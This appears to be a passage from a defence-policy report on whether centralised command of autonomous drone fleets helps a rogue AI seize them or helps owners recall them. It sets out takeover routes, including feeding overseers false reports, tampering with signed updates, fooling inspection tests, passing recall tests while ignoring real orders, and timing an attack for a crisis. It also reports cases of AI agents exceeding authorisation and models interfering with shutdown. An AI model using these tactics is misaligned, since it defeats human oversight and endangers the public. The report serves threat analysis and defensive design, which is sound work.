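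Lohn observes that large organisations can afford skilled teams to watch their networks around the clock and small ones can't, which favours central command. Suppose the fleet's owner employs 100 security staff, each working 40 of the week's 168 hours. At a single hub, about 24 of them are on duty at any moment. Spread over 100 separate centres, they leave each centre unwatched for about three-quarters of the week. A hub is therefore probably harder to break into, though an attacker who succeeds gains more. Even well-staffed organisations miss intruders. The SolarWinds attackers had access to the company's systems for at least nine months before October 2019, when they tested whether they could insert code into its products, and nobody exposed them until December 2020.

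An AI might not have to break in. In Shulman's scenario, AI systems take over the servers they already run on and the software meant to monitor them, while the people in charge keep receiving good reports and keep building. An AI planning tool inside the operations centre would start with much of the access that an outsider has to steal. The Zero Energy results have little bearing on this route, which depends on whether overseers notice that a trusted system has begun to pursue its own aims.

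Premise 2 also requires an AI that would try. On 28 July 2026 AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving the institute's research systems. They found that AI agents in a routine cyber test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The agents had open internet access and some of their safety filters were off, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In September AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (which reach a target through its suppliers) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. This behaviour is far from trying to seize military forces, but in both cases the AI went beyond what its overseers had authorised.

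The companies that run the strongest models can monitor their use and refuse dangerous requests. These safeguards offer less protection when comparable models are free to download. AISI found that V4-Pro, a downloadable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, performed about as well on cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI cautions that this finding does not show whether downloadable models will match the more recent jumps in performance.

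### Why units obey

A drone carries out commands from whoever holds the hub's key, whether that is the general, a thief or an AI. The Viasat attacker exploited the same weakness by sending what the company calls "legitimate, targeted management commands" to many modems at once. The modems carried them out and overwrote data they needed to get online. Access to the command channel was enough to do this. Viasat found no tampering with the modems' software and no evidence that the attacker had used the company's normal update process.

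The SolarWinds attackers inserted their code into a software update while an automated system was building it. They didn't change the company's stored source code, so a review of that code would have found nothing wrong. If an AI altered a drone software package in the same way, after the review but before the release officer signed it, the officer would put a genuine signature on the altered package. SolarWinds has since begun building its software in three separate environments and comparing the results, so that an intruder would have to corrupt all three.

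Designers can make units less obedient by building in limits, delaying unusual orders or requiring a second approval. CrowdStrike's customers had a similar protection because they could run the company's main software one or two versions behind the latest. But the file that caused the crashes was configuration data, which CrowdStrike sent to customers' machines without offering that choice or staging the release. A bug in CrowdStrike's checking program let the faulty file through, and the company trusted the process because four earlier files of the same kind had worked.

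An attacker will look for the path with the weakest checks. The owner of a drone fleet might test every new version of the flight software for weeks, but send out maps, no-fly boundaries and pictures of targets every night after a quick automatic check. A false boundary file could move the fleet's permitted area over a friendly city without any change to the software. The Pentagon's rule that weapons need new testing after software changes would help against this only if it also covered such files.

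Meyers (2024), in *Testimony of Adam Meyers*, told a congressional subcommittee that CrowdStrike now releases these files to one group of machines after another and can withdraw a file if problems appear. This works well against faults that appear immediately, but much less well against a deliberate change that stays dormant, because the early groups would show no problems. Customers ran the tampered SolarWinds updates for months without noticing.

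Premise 3 is therefore largely true of the networks companies have built, though not of every network engineers could build. When a person at the receiving end has to decide whether to carry out an instruction, fewer machines carry it out, and they do so more slowly. Some SolarWinds customers downloaded the tampered update but never installed it. CrowdStrike's file needed no such decision and crashed an average of about 109,000 machines for every minute it was available.

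### Whether the fleet can turn all at once

Soldiers who see a neighbouring unit mutiny can lock their gates and telephone headquarters. Premise 4 is that a networked fleet leaves no time for this. At KA-SAT, a flood of malicious traffic began making it hard for modems to stay online at about 03:02 UTC. Staff were still working on the problem at about 04:15, when large numbers of modems across Europe began to drop off the network in a second attack. Most were gone within 45 minutes, even though staff had had more than an hour's warning that something was wrong.

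Warnings from the drones would also pass through the hub. An AI that controlled the operations centre could show commanders 10,000 drones parked normally while their containers were opening. Crews at the sites would see what was happening and could warn others by telephone. If the launches were spread over 45 minutes, crews at the later sites might have time to remove some batteries.

However, turning a whole fleet at once takes preparation, which can expose the attacker. The SolarWinds intruders spied unnoticed for almost nine months, according to iTnews' *SolarWinds says "fewer than 18,000" customers compromised*. In early December 2020, FireEye, a security company and SolarWinds customer, uncovered the operation while investigating its own breach, and this discovery exposed the intruders everywhere. SolarWinds had issued a fix by 15 December, and a day later Microsoft's security software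 was removing the malicious code, according to ThaiCERT's *SolarWinds Orion Supply-chain Attack* (2020).

Central distribution also helps defenders, because if an AI puts the same dormant code in every drone, finding it in one reveals it in all of them. Suppose technicians examine 20 drones a day and each examination has a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing the code. Over 30 days, or 600 drones, they have about a 45 per cent chance of finding it. With a 1 in 100 chance per drone, they would almost certainly find it. These figures assume that the examinations are independent. If every technician uses the same test program and the AI has learned to fool it, 600 examinations are no more likely to find the code than one.

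An AI can reduce the risk of discovery by acting soon after installation, but it then reaches fewer drones. A package that activates within an hour reaches only the drones online in that hour, while one that waits a week reaches nearly all of them but gives technicians a week to find it.

The owners also can't count on undoing the change as quickly as it happened. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes, but many machines kept crashing before they could download the good version. Some recovered after a restart on a fast connection, and CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) gave instructions for repairing the rest by hand. The company introduced automated repair techniques on 22 July, and about 99 per cent of its Windows installations were back online by 29 July. Viasat could fix some modems over the air, but it shipped nearly 30,000 replacements within five weeks.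 Nobody in either case had set out to keep the owner from regaining control, whereas an AI that had replaced the drones' keys would also have blocked the owner's corrections.

### Who is left to refuse

Premise 5 concerns what happens after the hub is compromised. A drone can't refuse a properly authenticated order to fire on the capital, as an officer could, unless its designers build in a substitute for the officer's judgement. Forethought's main concern is that fully automated forces would let human plotters act without winning soldiers' support, and an AI acting for itself would have the same advantage.

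Crews would still charge the drones' batteries, load their warheads and open their container lids. An AI in the operations centre could forge the operator's approval of each target, so the remaining ways to refuse are physical. A crew can leave a battery uncharged or park a truck across a container lid, much as Minuteman security teams once did with silos. This works best before launch and against drones that need frequent attention. Crews have few chances to refuse when a drone sits in a sealed container for months, fully charged and armed.

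### From disabling to directing

No one turned a fleet of machines to a new purpose in any of the three cases. The modems and computers stopped working, and the SolarWinds intruders used only a small part of the access they had gained. Up to 18,000 customers downloaded the tampered updates, and SolarWinds estimates that the intruders hacked fewer than 100 of them. The US government counted roughly 100 companies and nine federal agencies, according to SecurityWeek.

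Some SolarWinds customers were out of reach because they had not installed the update or had installed it on a server without internet access. The intruders apparently chose to leave most of the others alone, since spies want to stay hidden. The low figure therefore reflects their aims more than their abilities. It also reflects the extra work of sending further malicious software to each organisation they chose. An AI could run many copies of itself to do such work. Drones of one type are also nearly identical, whereas each SolarWinds customer had a different network.

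The KA-SAT attack may include a small example of redirection. The first flood of traffic came from modems in Ukraine, or from equipment attached to them, and when staff forced some offline, others took their place. Viasat does not say whether the attacker had taken over customers' devices or was using its own. Even if they were customers' devices, a modem needs no new capabilities to send junk traffic.

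Futter draws the same distinction for nuclear weapons, between attacks that stop them from working and attacks that cause their use. He argues that the two require different, partly conflicting protections, which is the always/never problem applied to hacking. In his view, the United States and Russia, and to a lesser extent China, have prioritized the ability to fire. An owner who made the same choice for drones would make them harder to disable and easier to seize.

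To retask the fleet, meaning to direct it to a purpose of its own, an AI needs more than access:

| What the AI needs | What the operations centre would give it | What it would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Mission data, such as routes, maps and pictures of targets | Data for the missions the owners had planned | Data for targets the owners never meant to attack |
| Fuel or battery charge | A list of the drones that are ready | Crews to recharge the others, and any way to extend their range |
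| Munitions | Remote arming, if the design allows it | Warheads for unarmed drones, and a way past physical safety switches |
| Knowledge of each weapon type | Software that turns a task into instructions for each type | Control of types that the software does not support |
| Feedback | The drones' positions and camera pictures | A second link if the owners cut the first |

Together, such shortages could greatly reduce the number of drones an AI could use in an attack. Suppose that on an ordinary night 90 per cent of the 10,000 drones are online, 80 per cent are charged, 70 per cent have warheads fitted and half are within range of something the AI wants to attack. If these conditions are independent, about 2,500 drones meet all four. During a military crisis, crews would charge and arm nearly all the drones. If 95 per cent were online, 95 per cent charged and 95 per cent armed, with half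 still in range, the AI would have about 4,300. These figures are invented, but the gap between the number of drones the AI could disable and the number it could direct is smallest when the owners are preparing to fight. An AI that could choose when to act might therefore wait for a crisis.

The gap also depends on which part of the hub the AI controls. An intruder with only the update server has to write working flight software for each type of drone before it can direct drones of that type. Malicious code usually fits only the system it was written for. SolarWinds found the intruders' code in none of its more than 70 other products. An intruder in the operations centre needs far less expertise, because the owner's software already translates tasks into instructions for each drone. The Pentagon's planned software for commanding mixed fleets in plain language would do this for many types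 at once, supplying much of the specialist knowledge that an intruder would otherwise lack.

An AI that wrote its own flight software would also need it to work the first time. CrowdStrike had a testing process and years of experience with its own product, yet one faulty file crashed 8.5 million computers. A similar mistake by the AI would ground the fleet it was trying to steal. The SolarWinds attackers rehearsed in October 2019, about five months before their malicious code began to reach customers. An AI could practise in simulation, or on the owner's test drones if nobody was watching closely.

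AISI's tests do not measure any of this. In Zero Energy, AISI asked the models to recover one administrator's credential but did not ask them to run the company afterwards.

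## How one recall order could stop a rogue fleet

An intruder can launch 10,000 drones from one place through a central network, but the owners can use the same network to stop them. A mass recall, meaning a stop order sent to all or most units at once, could end a takeover attempt before most of the drones had done anything. The owners of a scattered force would have to find and stop each part separately. On this argument, central command lowers the danger even if it makes the initial break-in more rewarding, because an AI gains little from taking drones it cannot keep control of.

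### Damage potential

Paul Scharre is a defence analyst who earlier helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) defines damage potential as the harm a failing autonomous system could do before a human operator could correct it. A weapon's damage potential depends on its payload, targets, rate of attack, ammunition and range, and on the delay before correction. A bomber with 40,000 pounds of bombs has far more damage potential than a small drone with a pistol, even if both choose their own targets.

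Scharre also wants armed forces to add up the damage potential of all weapons of one type, because identical weapons share the same software flaws. Eight F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computer systems when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. An AI that controls the hub can cause a shared failure like this on purpose.

Suppose the AI launches the imaginary fleet against a city an hour's flight away. Each of the 100 sites launches one drone a minute, so the sites are empty after 100 minutes. The number of drones that hit the city depends on when a recall takes effect:

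| Minutes from first launch to recall | Drones that have hit the city |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 60 | 0 |
| 90 | 3,000 |
| 120 | 6,000 |
| 360 (six hours) | 10,000 |

Multiplying the rate of attack by the time to correction, a formula Scharre does not give, would overstate the damage potential here. At 100 hits a minute for six hours, the result would be 36,000 hits, but the fleet has only 10,000 drones and each can attack only once. With the target an hour away, a recall within the first hour would prevent every hit, while a recall after three hours would prevent none because all the drones would already have attacked. If the target were ten minutes away, the first drones would hit after ten minutes and the last after about 110. A rogue AI that expected a recall would therefore prefer nearby targets.

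A recall order stops more drones when the attack is slower. If the AI launched only ten drones a minute, 3,000 would have hit the distant city after six hours, and a recall would still stop the other 7,000.

An unprepared force with separate centres could easily take six hours to stop. Suppose the AI has got into all 100 centres through a flaw they share. Three officers telephone the centres, and each call takes ten minutes because they have to prove who they are and persuade the staff to shut everything down. They need 34 rounds of calls, or 5 hours and 40 minutes. If they begin with the first launch and each centre can stop its own drones, the early calls save about 3,150 drones, and about 6,850 hit the city. Twenty officers would reach all 100 centres in 50 minutes and save the whole fleet, so separate command is slow to stop mainly when nobody has prepared for it.

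The hub gets a large advantage in this comparison because the example assumes that its recall order works.

### Stopping Patriot by hand

The US Army's Patriot system shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only when an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing the pilots.

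*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how commanders tried to stop this. Hawley, an engineering psychologist, worked on Patriot for decades and led the Army's study of the human errors involved. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, which allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. Afterwards commanders put the launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode and keep tracking targets, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. They apparently wanted a second check before each shot.

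Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers brought to ready, intending only to prepare them. The batteries below him were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Its missile searched for the ballistic missile with its own seeker and found the F-18 instead.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, withdrew their authority to fire, even in self-defence. No Patriot unit launched another missile in that war.

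The case partly supports the recall argument, because one authority stopped a whole class of weapons without special technology. But the order worked because crews received it and complied. Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* points out that Patriot's operators also had physical access and could disable the system themselves. If operators cannot reach a malfunctioning weapon, it may keep attacking until it runs out of ammunition. Crews can reach drones in containers but not in flight. Patriot's software also had no aims of its own, so nobody was trying to countermand the Air Force.

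### Networks stopped through their own centres

People have also used a network's own centre to switch off or clean up its machines. Emotet was a botnet, a network of computers that criminals had infected and could instruct from their own servers. The US Justice Department counted more than 1.6 million infected computers between April 2020 and January 2021. In January 2021 police and prosecutors from eight countries took over the servers. German police then sent the infected computers an update that made the malware uninstall itself on 25 April 2021. Criminals rebuilt Emotet on new servers that November.

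PlugX is malware that Chinese state-backed hackers used for spying, according to the Justice Department. Infected computers kept contacting one internet address for instructions. Sekoia, a French security company, gained control of that address in 2023, and French investigators helped work out how to trigger a self-delete command already built into the malware. The FBI tested the command to check that it did no other harm, then obtained court warrants to send it to computers in the United States. By the time the last warrant expired in January 2025, the command had removed PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks. It worked only on computers that contacted that address. This version of PlugX also spread by USB stick, so an infected stick that was unplugged at the time could later reinfect a cleaned computer.

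The case closest to a battlefield is Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Ukrainian forces depend on it, and Russian forces had also been using it through terminals they were not supposed to have. In early February 2026, SpaceX and the Ukrainian government restricted service in Ukraine to registered terminals. Ukraine's defence minister at the time, Mykhailo Fedorov, said this had blocked the Russian ones. Any terminal missing from the list lost its connection, so SpaceX did not have to identify each Russian terminal. The rule also cut off some Ukrainian users who had not yet registered.

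In all three cases, the side that sent the stop order controlled the centre at the time. The police had already seized Emotet's servers when they sent out their update. A rogue AI in the operations centre would still have its servers, so the drones' owners would have to retake the centre first or send the recall from somewhere else. Emotet also supports the argument that networks are easy to seize, since the police gained control of a very large number of computers by taking a few hundred servers.

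A recall of the drone fleet therefore needs more than a network that reaches every drone:

- Someone notices that the fleet is acting against its owners.
- A commander accepts disarming it.
- The order reaches the drones.
- The drones obey it.
- The attacker cannot reverse it.

### Noticing in time

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre after the Patriot shootdowns, described an operator's day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He wanted to know how crews could be alert at the right moment. Hawley thinks people are very bad at this kind of work. Operators who watch a machine that is nearly always right stop checking it, and when it fails they are slower to notice and take over. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

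People can also notice a fault without understanding it. In Scharre's account of the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot switched itself off. Within 11 seconds the pilots had correctly identified the problem, and the aircraft was still flying normally. They then misread what it was doing until it crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

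A commander who sees 100 drones leave their containers has a similar problem. The launch could be a colleague's order, an exercise, a software fault or a takeover. If the drones are an hour from their target, the commander may have time to telephone the sites and find out, but if they are ten minutes away, the commander will probably have to decide without knowing.

A drone launch is hard to miss, but the AI's preparations are easier to hide. The SolarWinds intruders, for example, stayed hidden in the company's systems for more than a year. While the AI is preparing, a recall would probably still work, but nobody would have a reason to send one. By the time the drones launch, the AI may already have changed the software that receives the recall. Stopping the fleet therefore depends mainly on whether the owners detect the preparations, and a recall order doesn't help them do that.

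A fleet could also be stopped automatically, without anyone having to notice a problem. On 6 May 2010 an automated sale of shares interacted with high-speed trading programs, and the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 per cent in minutes. Regulators responded with "circuit breakers", which halt trading automatically when prices plunge. Defense One suggests that people could act as circuit breakers for autonomous weapons, but designers could also copy the automatic version and halt the fleet whenever launches exceed some rate. This would save the minutes a commander spends working out what is happening, but it would also let an enemy, or a rogue AI with other forces, ground the fleet by faking the trigger.

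### Accepting disarmament

When the Air Force withdrew Patriot's authority to fire, it also gave up most of the protection Patriot offered. Units could now engage only with specific permission, and Hawley notes that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for anyone to ask. He says the decision "took Patriot out of the fight" and, luckily, there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot down. The Air Force took this step only after the second shootdown. After the first, commanders had put Patriot on standby, which kept the system available.

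A commander who suspects that an AI has taken the fleet must weigh the damage a recall could prevent against the harm of a false alarm. Suppose a hijacked fleet would do 100 units of damage, all of which a working recall would prevent. In peacetime, grounding the fleet by mistake does 5 units of harm through cancelled patrols and a day of inspections. The commander should then order a recall if the chance of a hijack is above about 5 per cent, which is 5 divided by 105. In wartime, a false alarm might do 60 units of harm because the enemy would attack while the drones were down, so the chance would have to exceed about 38 per cent.

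These numbers are invented, but even with different numbers, the more a country needs its drones, the more evidence its commanders will want before recalling them. This gives a rogue AI a second reason to act during a war, when more drones are charged and armed. The AI could also make an early warning look like an enemy trick to get the fleet grounded.

Commanders would accept a recall more readily if they could reverse it quickly. If crews could check a drone and return it to service within an hour, a false alarm would do less harm, and commanders could act on weaker evidence. But whatever makes it easy for crews to return drones to service may also help the AI return them.

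Commanders may also trust the system too much. In 1992, eleven years before the shootdowns, Hawley wrote a paper warning about the Army's reliance on Patriot's automatic mode. An investigator later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

### Reaching the drones

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone hit a wall in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators concluded from the wreckage that operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. Once it was close, it chose its exact target itself, most likely the propane tanks. They also concluded that it navigated by comparing the ground below with stored images and had no antenna.

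Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* adds that the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which sent radio signals. TechRadar's *Ukraine drone chief targeted by $20 million Russian bounty* gives conflicting accounts of whether the drone or a person picked the final target. On either account, nobody could have called the drone back after launch. It would continue its attack, like a bomber crew that lost radio contact after receiving its attack order.

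This makes a large difference to a recall. In the same attack on the city an hour away, if the recall goes out 70 minutes after the first launch, 7,000 drones have already left, 1,000 of them have hit the city, and 3,000 are still in their containers.

- If the drones keep their radio links until the last ten minutes of flight, the recall reaches 5,000 in the air and the 3,000 in containers. It saves 8,000.
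- If they fly without antennas, the recall reaches only the 3,000 in containers, and only if the containers themselves are connected.

Drones without antennas can't be recalled, but they are also safe from hijacking in flight. But someone still has to load each drone's route and target before launch. If a central system does this for the whole fleet, a rogue AI that controls the system can load its own targets. Central loading with no radio link is therefore the worst combination for recall, because nobody can stop the attack after launch.

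Jamming pushes armed forces towards autonomous drones. According to TechRadar, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, Robert Brovdi, predicted in September 2024 that Ukraine's drones would no longer need human pilots within six to eight months. That did not happen, and Kramer reports that Russia's autonomous Molniyas are still experimental. But Russia and Ukraine have both tested drones that select their own targets, and the Molniya's onboard computer costs only a few hundred dollars. A fleet that could be fully recalled when its owners bought it may become harder to recall as they adapt it to jamming.

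### Getting the drones to obey

Defense One notes that a software "kill switch" works only if the communication link is intact and the system still responds to commands. A drone may stop responding because an attacker has changed its software, the software is faulty, or its onboard AI is pursuing its own aims.

If an attacker has used the update server to delete the stop function, the owners may not find out until they try to use it. Owners could test for this by recalling a few randomly chosen drones every week. If half the fleet had lost the function, a test of ten drones would miss the problem only about once in a thousand times. But an AI that knew when a test was under way could make the drones respond to the test and ignore the real order.

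Ordinary software faults could also stop a recall order from working. Scharre cites estimates that the software industry averages 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, and that rigorous testing can reduce this to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even the lowest rate would leave about 2,000 errors. NASA eliminated the errors in the space shuttle's roughly 500,000 lines of code, but its process was too labour-intensive to be practical for much larger programs. A stop function can be small enough to check that thoroughly, but it will still be unreliable if it depends on the rest of the drone's software, because a drone whose main program has crashed may not be able to run it. Similarly, many of the computers that CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed could not stay on long enough to download the correction.

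An onboard AI could also make recall harder. In tests published in 2025 by the non-profit Palisade Research, some language models interfered with attempts to shut them down during simulated tasks. The programs that steer today's small drones are much simpler, so the result would matter more if armed forces put general-purpose AI models in charge of individual drones.

When the drones ignore the recall, crews can still disable them by hand. Suppose each site has five technicians, who each remove one battery a minute from the moment the first drone launches, while the site keeps launching one drone a minute. After about 17 minutes, about 83 drones would be disabled and 17 launched. Across the fleet, about 1,700 drones would launch instead of 10,000. That is much better than the six-hour telephone recall, and it does not depend on the hub. But it requires crews at every site who recognise what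 is happening and can open the containers safely while drones are launching from them.

### Making the stop last

The Patriot standby order failed because one officer's ambiguous order undid it. The automation was still running, so as soon as the launchers returned to ready, one fired. If drones land on a recall but stay switched on and connected, anyone who can send a valid start order can launch them again, and an AI that still holds the operations centre's key could do so immediately. If the drones follow the latest valid order, an AI that repeats its start order every second will override a commander's single recall.

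The owners could replace the key, but they would normally do that through the update server, which the AI may also control. If they can't replace it, they have to disconnect the drones physically before the AI can reactivate them. Five technicians would need about 20 minutes to remove the batteries from 100 grounded drones, so with a crew at every site, the recall has to hold for only that long. If there are only 20 crews, and each covers five sites an hour's drive apart, each crew needs 5 hours and 40 minutes, including the driving. The drones at the last site stay armed and connected for most of that time.

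Designers can close this gap by making the stop order final, so that a drone that receives it will not fly again until a technician resets it by hand. The owners would then have as much time as they needed. But a false stop order would also ground the fleet until technicians had visited every site. This is a smaller version of the Strategic Air Command's old objection to destruct codes.

Even a successful recall does not remove the attacker. The people behind the Emotet botnet lost every infected computer and resumed operating within seven months. An AI that had copied itself elsewhere could try again with a different fleet, or with the same one after its owners restored it.

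### What current rules require

US policy requires a way to switch off autonomous weapons, but it doesn't require a way to recall them all at once. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires controls that give trained operators clear procedures for turning a system's functions on and off. If a weapon can't finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or request further input from an operator. The directive also applies the department's AI ethics principles, one of which calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that behave in unintended ways.

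These rules don't specify how fast deactivation must be, whether it must work from a distance, or whether one order must be able to stop every weapon of a type. Operators who could switch off only one drone at a time would probably satisfy them. Hawley's experience is a reason for caution about such requirements in general. For about 20 years, he writes, air-defence systems had to operate under "positive human control", which nobody ever clearly defined, so officials could claim to meet the requirement by having a person sit at the controls.

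International rules are less developed. A group of government experts has been discussing lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular types of weapon. The group's December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), says that countries should, among other measures, make sure that someone can switch such a weapon off in good time "and/or" build in a way for it to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.

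Because of the "and/or", a weapon could meet this standard without any radio link if it destroyed itself after a set time. The Molniya may not have met even that standard, since Ukrainian officials told Kramer that some of the AI-guided drones Russia tested had not exploded and were recovered intact. Another clause would limit how long a weapon can operate by itself, how far it can go and how many attacks it can make, which would reduce the damage it could do even if a recall failed. The draft defines these weapons as ones that "can" identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. It is unclear whether that covers the imaginary drones, which could attack alone but wait for an operator's approval.

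The experts' talks ended on 5 September 2026 with a final report that Human Rights Watch called "significantly watered down", according to TechRadar. In a United Nations transcript, a delegation that appears to be Turkey's says the text's references to human control create no new legal standards and do not require constant human control over a weapon.

The convention's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty, although seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed negotiations on binding rules. Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that countries agreed to spend two more years "elaborating" a possible accord. Decisions under the convention need consensus, so any one country can block them, and campaigners blamed Russia and the United States for weakening the result. According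 to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the expert group may still recommend a binding protocol. Until countries adopt one, no treaty specifically requires that autonomous weapons can be recalled.

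## Weighing the two effects with numbers

The hub gives a rogue AI a way to take the fleet and gives the owners a way to stop the AI. Which effect is larger depends on how likely each danger is and how often a stop order would work. The small model below is this report's own illustration, and its inputs are invented because nobody has measured them. It is useful for showing how the answer changes with the inputs.

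### Three designs and two threats

Suppose the 10,000 drones face two threats in a given year. There is a 2 per cent chance that a rogue AI takes the hub, and a 1 per cent chance that the drones' onboard AI starts to pursue its own aims because of a flaw the manufacturer didn't know about when installing it. The second threat exists with or without a hub. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the two never happen in the same year, so their probabilities can be added. In either case, the takeover succeeds if the owners fail to stop the drones.

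The owners can choose between three designs:

- **Design A** has one hub, and the stop order goes through it. If an AI holds the hub, the recall works only 10 per cent of the time, because the owners must first win the hub back. If the drones' own software goes wrong, the recall works 80 per cent of the time.
- **Design B** has no network connecting the drones, so an AI has no hub to take, but crews with telephones and tools manage to stop rogue drones only 20 per cent of the time.
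- **Design C** has a hub and a separate stop path with its own keys and radio link. The path works 80 per cent of the time in both cases.

| Design | AI takes the hub, and stopping fails | Drones' software goes wrong, and stopping fails | Total risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 × 0.9 = 1.8% | 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.2% | 2.0% |
| B | 0 | 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.8% | 0.8% |
| C | 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.4% | 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.2% | 0.6% |

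With these inputs, an ordinary network makes a takeover two and a half times as likely as no network. Compared with design B, design A adds 1.8 percentage points of risk through the hub and removes 0.6 points through better recall. Design C also removes 0.6 points but adds only 0.4, so its risk is 0.2 points lower than design B's.

That lead is fragile. If the separate path worked only 70 per cent of the time after an AI took the hub, design C's risk would be 0.02 × 0.3 + 0.002, or 0.8 per cent, the same as design B's. Design C would also lose its lead if the chance of an AI taking the hub rose from 2 to 3 per cent. An owner would need good evidence about both numbers before preferring design C to no network.

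Design A would be safer than design B if the chance that the drones' own software goes wrong were above 3 per cent instead of 1 per cent. At exactly 3 per cent, both designs would carry a risk of 2.4 per cent. Above that, the onboard software would be more dangerous than the hub, which is most plausible for a force that guards its hub well and puts a general-purpose AI on every drone.

### Ten centres in place of one

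Owners who want a network could also split it. Suppose ten centres command 1,000 drones each, with separate staff, keys and update servers. Each centre has fewer guards than a single hub would, so assume an AI has a 10 per cent chance of taking any given centre, compared with 2 per cent for one well-guarded hub. These are the chances of gaining control, not counting any later attempt to recall the drones.

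The comparison depends on the share of the drones the AI needs, which can be small, as in the coups that Forethought mentions. An AI that needs 30 per cent of the drones has to take three centres, and one that needs a majority has to take six.

If the ten break-ins are independent, the chance that three particular centres fall and the other seven hold is 0.1³ × 0.9⁷, or about 0.05 per cent. There are 120 ways to choose three centres from ten, so the chance that exactly three fall is 5.7 per cent. The chance that three or more fall is 7.0 per cent. The last column of the table adds a 2 per cent chance of a shared flaw that opens all ten centres at once.

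| Centres the AI must take | Ten independent centres | Ten centres with a 2% shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 66% |
| 2 | 26% | 28% |
| 3 | 7.0% | 8.9% |
| 4 | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 0.16% | 2.2% |
| 6 | 0.015% | 2.0% |

The single hub carries a risk of 2 per cent in every row, because an AI that takes it controls all the drones. Ten independent centres are riskier than one hub if the AI needs three centres or fewer, and safer if it needs four or more. If it needs a majority of the centres, the risk is less than a hundredth of the single hub's.

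The shared flaw raises the chance of losing six centres from 0.015 per cent to 2.0 per cent, which is no better than the hub. An AI that needs fewer centres can still take them more easily than the hub. Splitting command protects against a majority seizure only if a shared flaw is less likely than a successful attack on the hub.

The result for low thresholds depends on how well the owners guard small centres. If they could protect every centre as well as the hub, each would have a 2 per cent chance of falling, and the chance of losing three or more independent centres would be about 0.09 per cent. If each centre had about a 6 per cent chance of falling, the chance of losing three or more would match the hub's 2 per cent.

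Splitting the fleet also raises the average number of drones an AI takes, from 200 with the hub to 1,000 with ten centres that each have a 10 per cent chance of being seized. If every stolen drone does the same harm, the expected harm is five times as high for the split fleet, even though a majority seizure is far less likely. If the AI achieves nothing below its threshold, only the chance of reaching that threshold matters, as shown in the table.

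### Why separate centres fail together

Reliability engineers call the problem common-cause failure, in which one event disables several parts that were supposed to back each other up. Suppose a plant has two cooling pumps, and each fails 1 in 100 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together 1 in 10,000 times. If the pumps also share a power supply that fails 1 in 1,000 times, the plant loses both about 1 in 900 times, and a third pump on the same supply would hardly help. One DC-10 had three redundant hydraulic lines, but they all ran through the same part of the plane, and an accident there destroyed all three.

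Engineers often estimate the effect by assuming that a fixed fraction of each part's failures, called beta, comes from causes that disable every part at once. In the ten-centre example, each centre has an 11.8 per cent chance of falling once the shared flaw is included. The flaw accounts for 2 percentage points of that, so beta is about 17 per cent. Splitting the fleet into 100 centres would not reduce those 2 points.

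Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make almost the same calculation for methods of keeping AI systems safe. Ten independent safeguards that each fail 10 per cent of the time would all fail at once in one case in ten billion. If their failures were perfectly correlated, all ten would fail 10 per cent of the time, so ten safeguards would protect no better than one.

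Real safeguards fall somewhere in between, and experiments on software give some idea where. In 1986 Knight and Leveson had 27 students independently write the same missile-defence program to test whether their mistakes would be independent. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, using the original specification for a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They tried 69 combinations of agent software, AI model and programming language, and 48 of the programs passed a 200-case entry test. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult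 or ambiguous parts of the specification.

Ten drone centres could share a flaw without sharing any code. If each centre hired different programmers but gave them the same unclear rule about where a drone may fly, several teams might misread it in the same way.

Diversity still helped in the experiment. Ron and colleagues simulated every possible group of three programs, with the majority deciding each case. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for one program to 131 for a group, and 11,844 of the 17,296 groups never failed. Partial independence is therefore useful against accidents, but less useful against an intruder, who would search for inputs on which the programs fail together rather than draw inputs at random.

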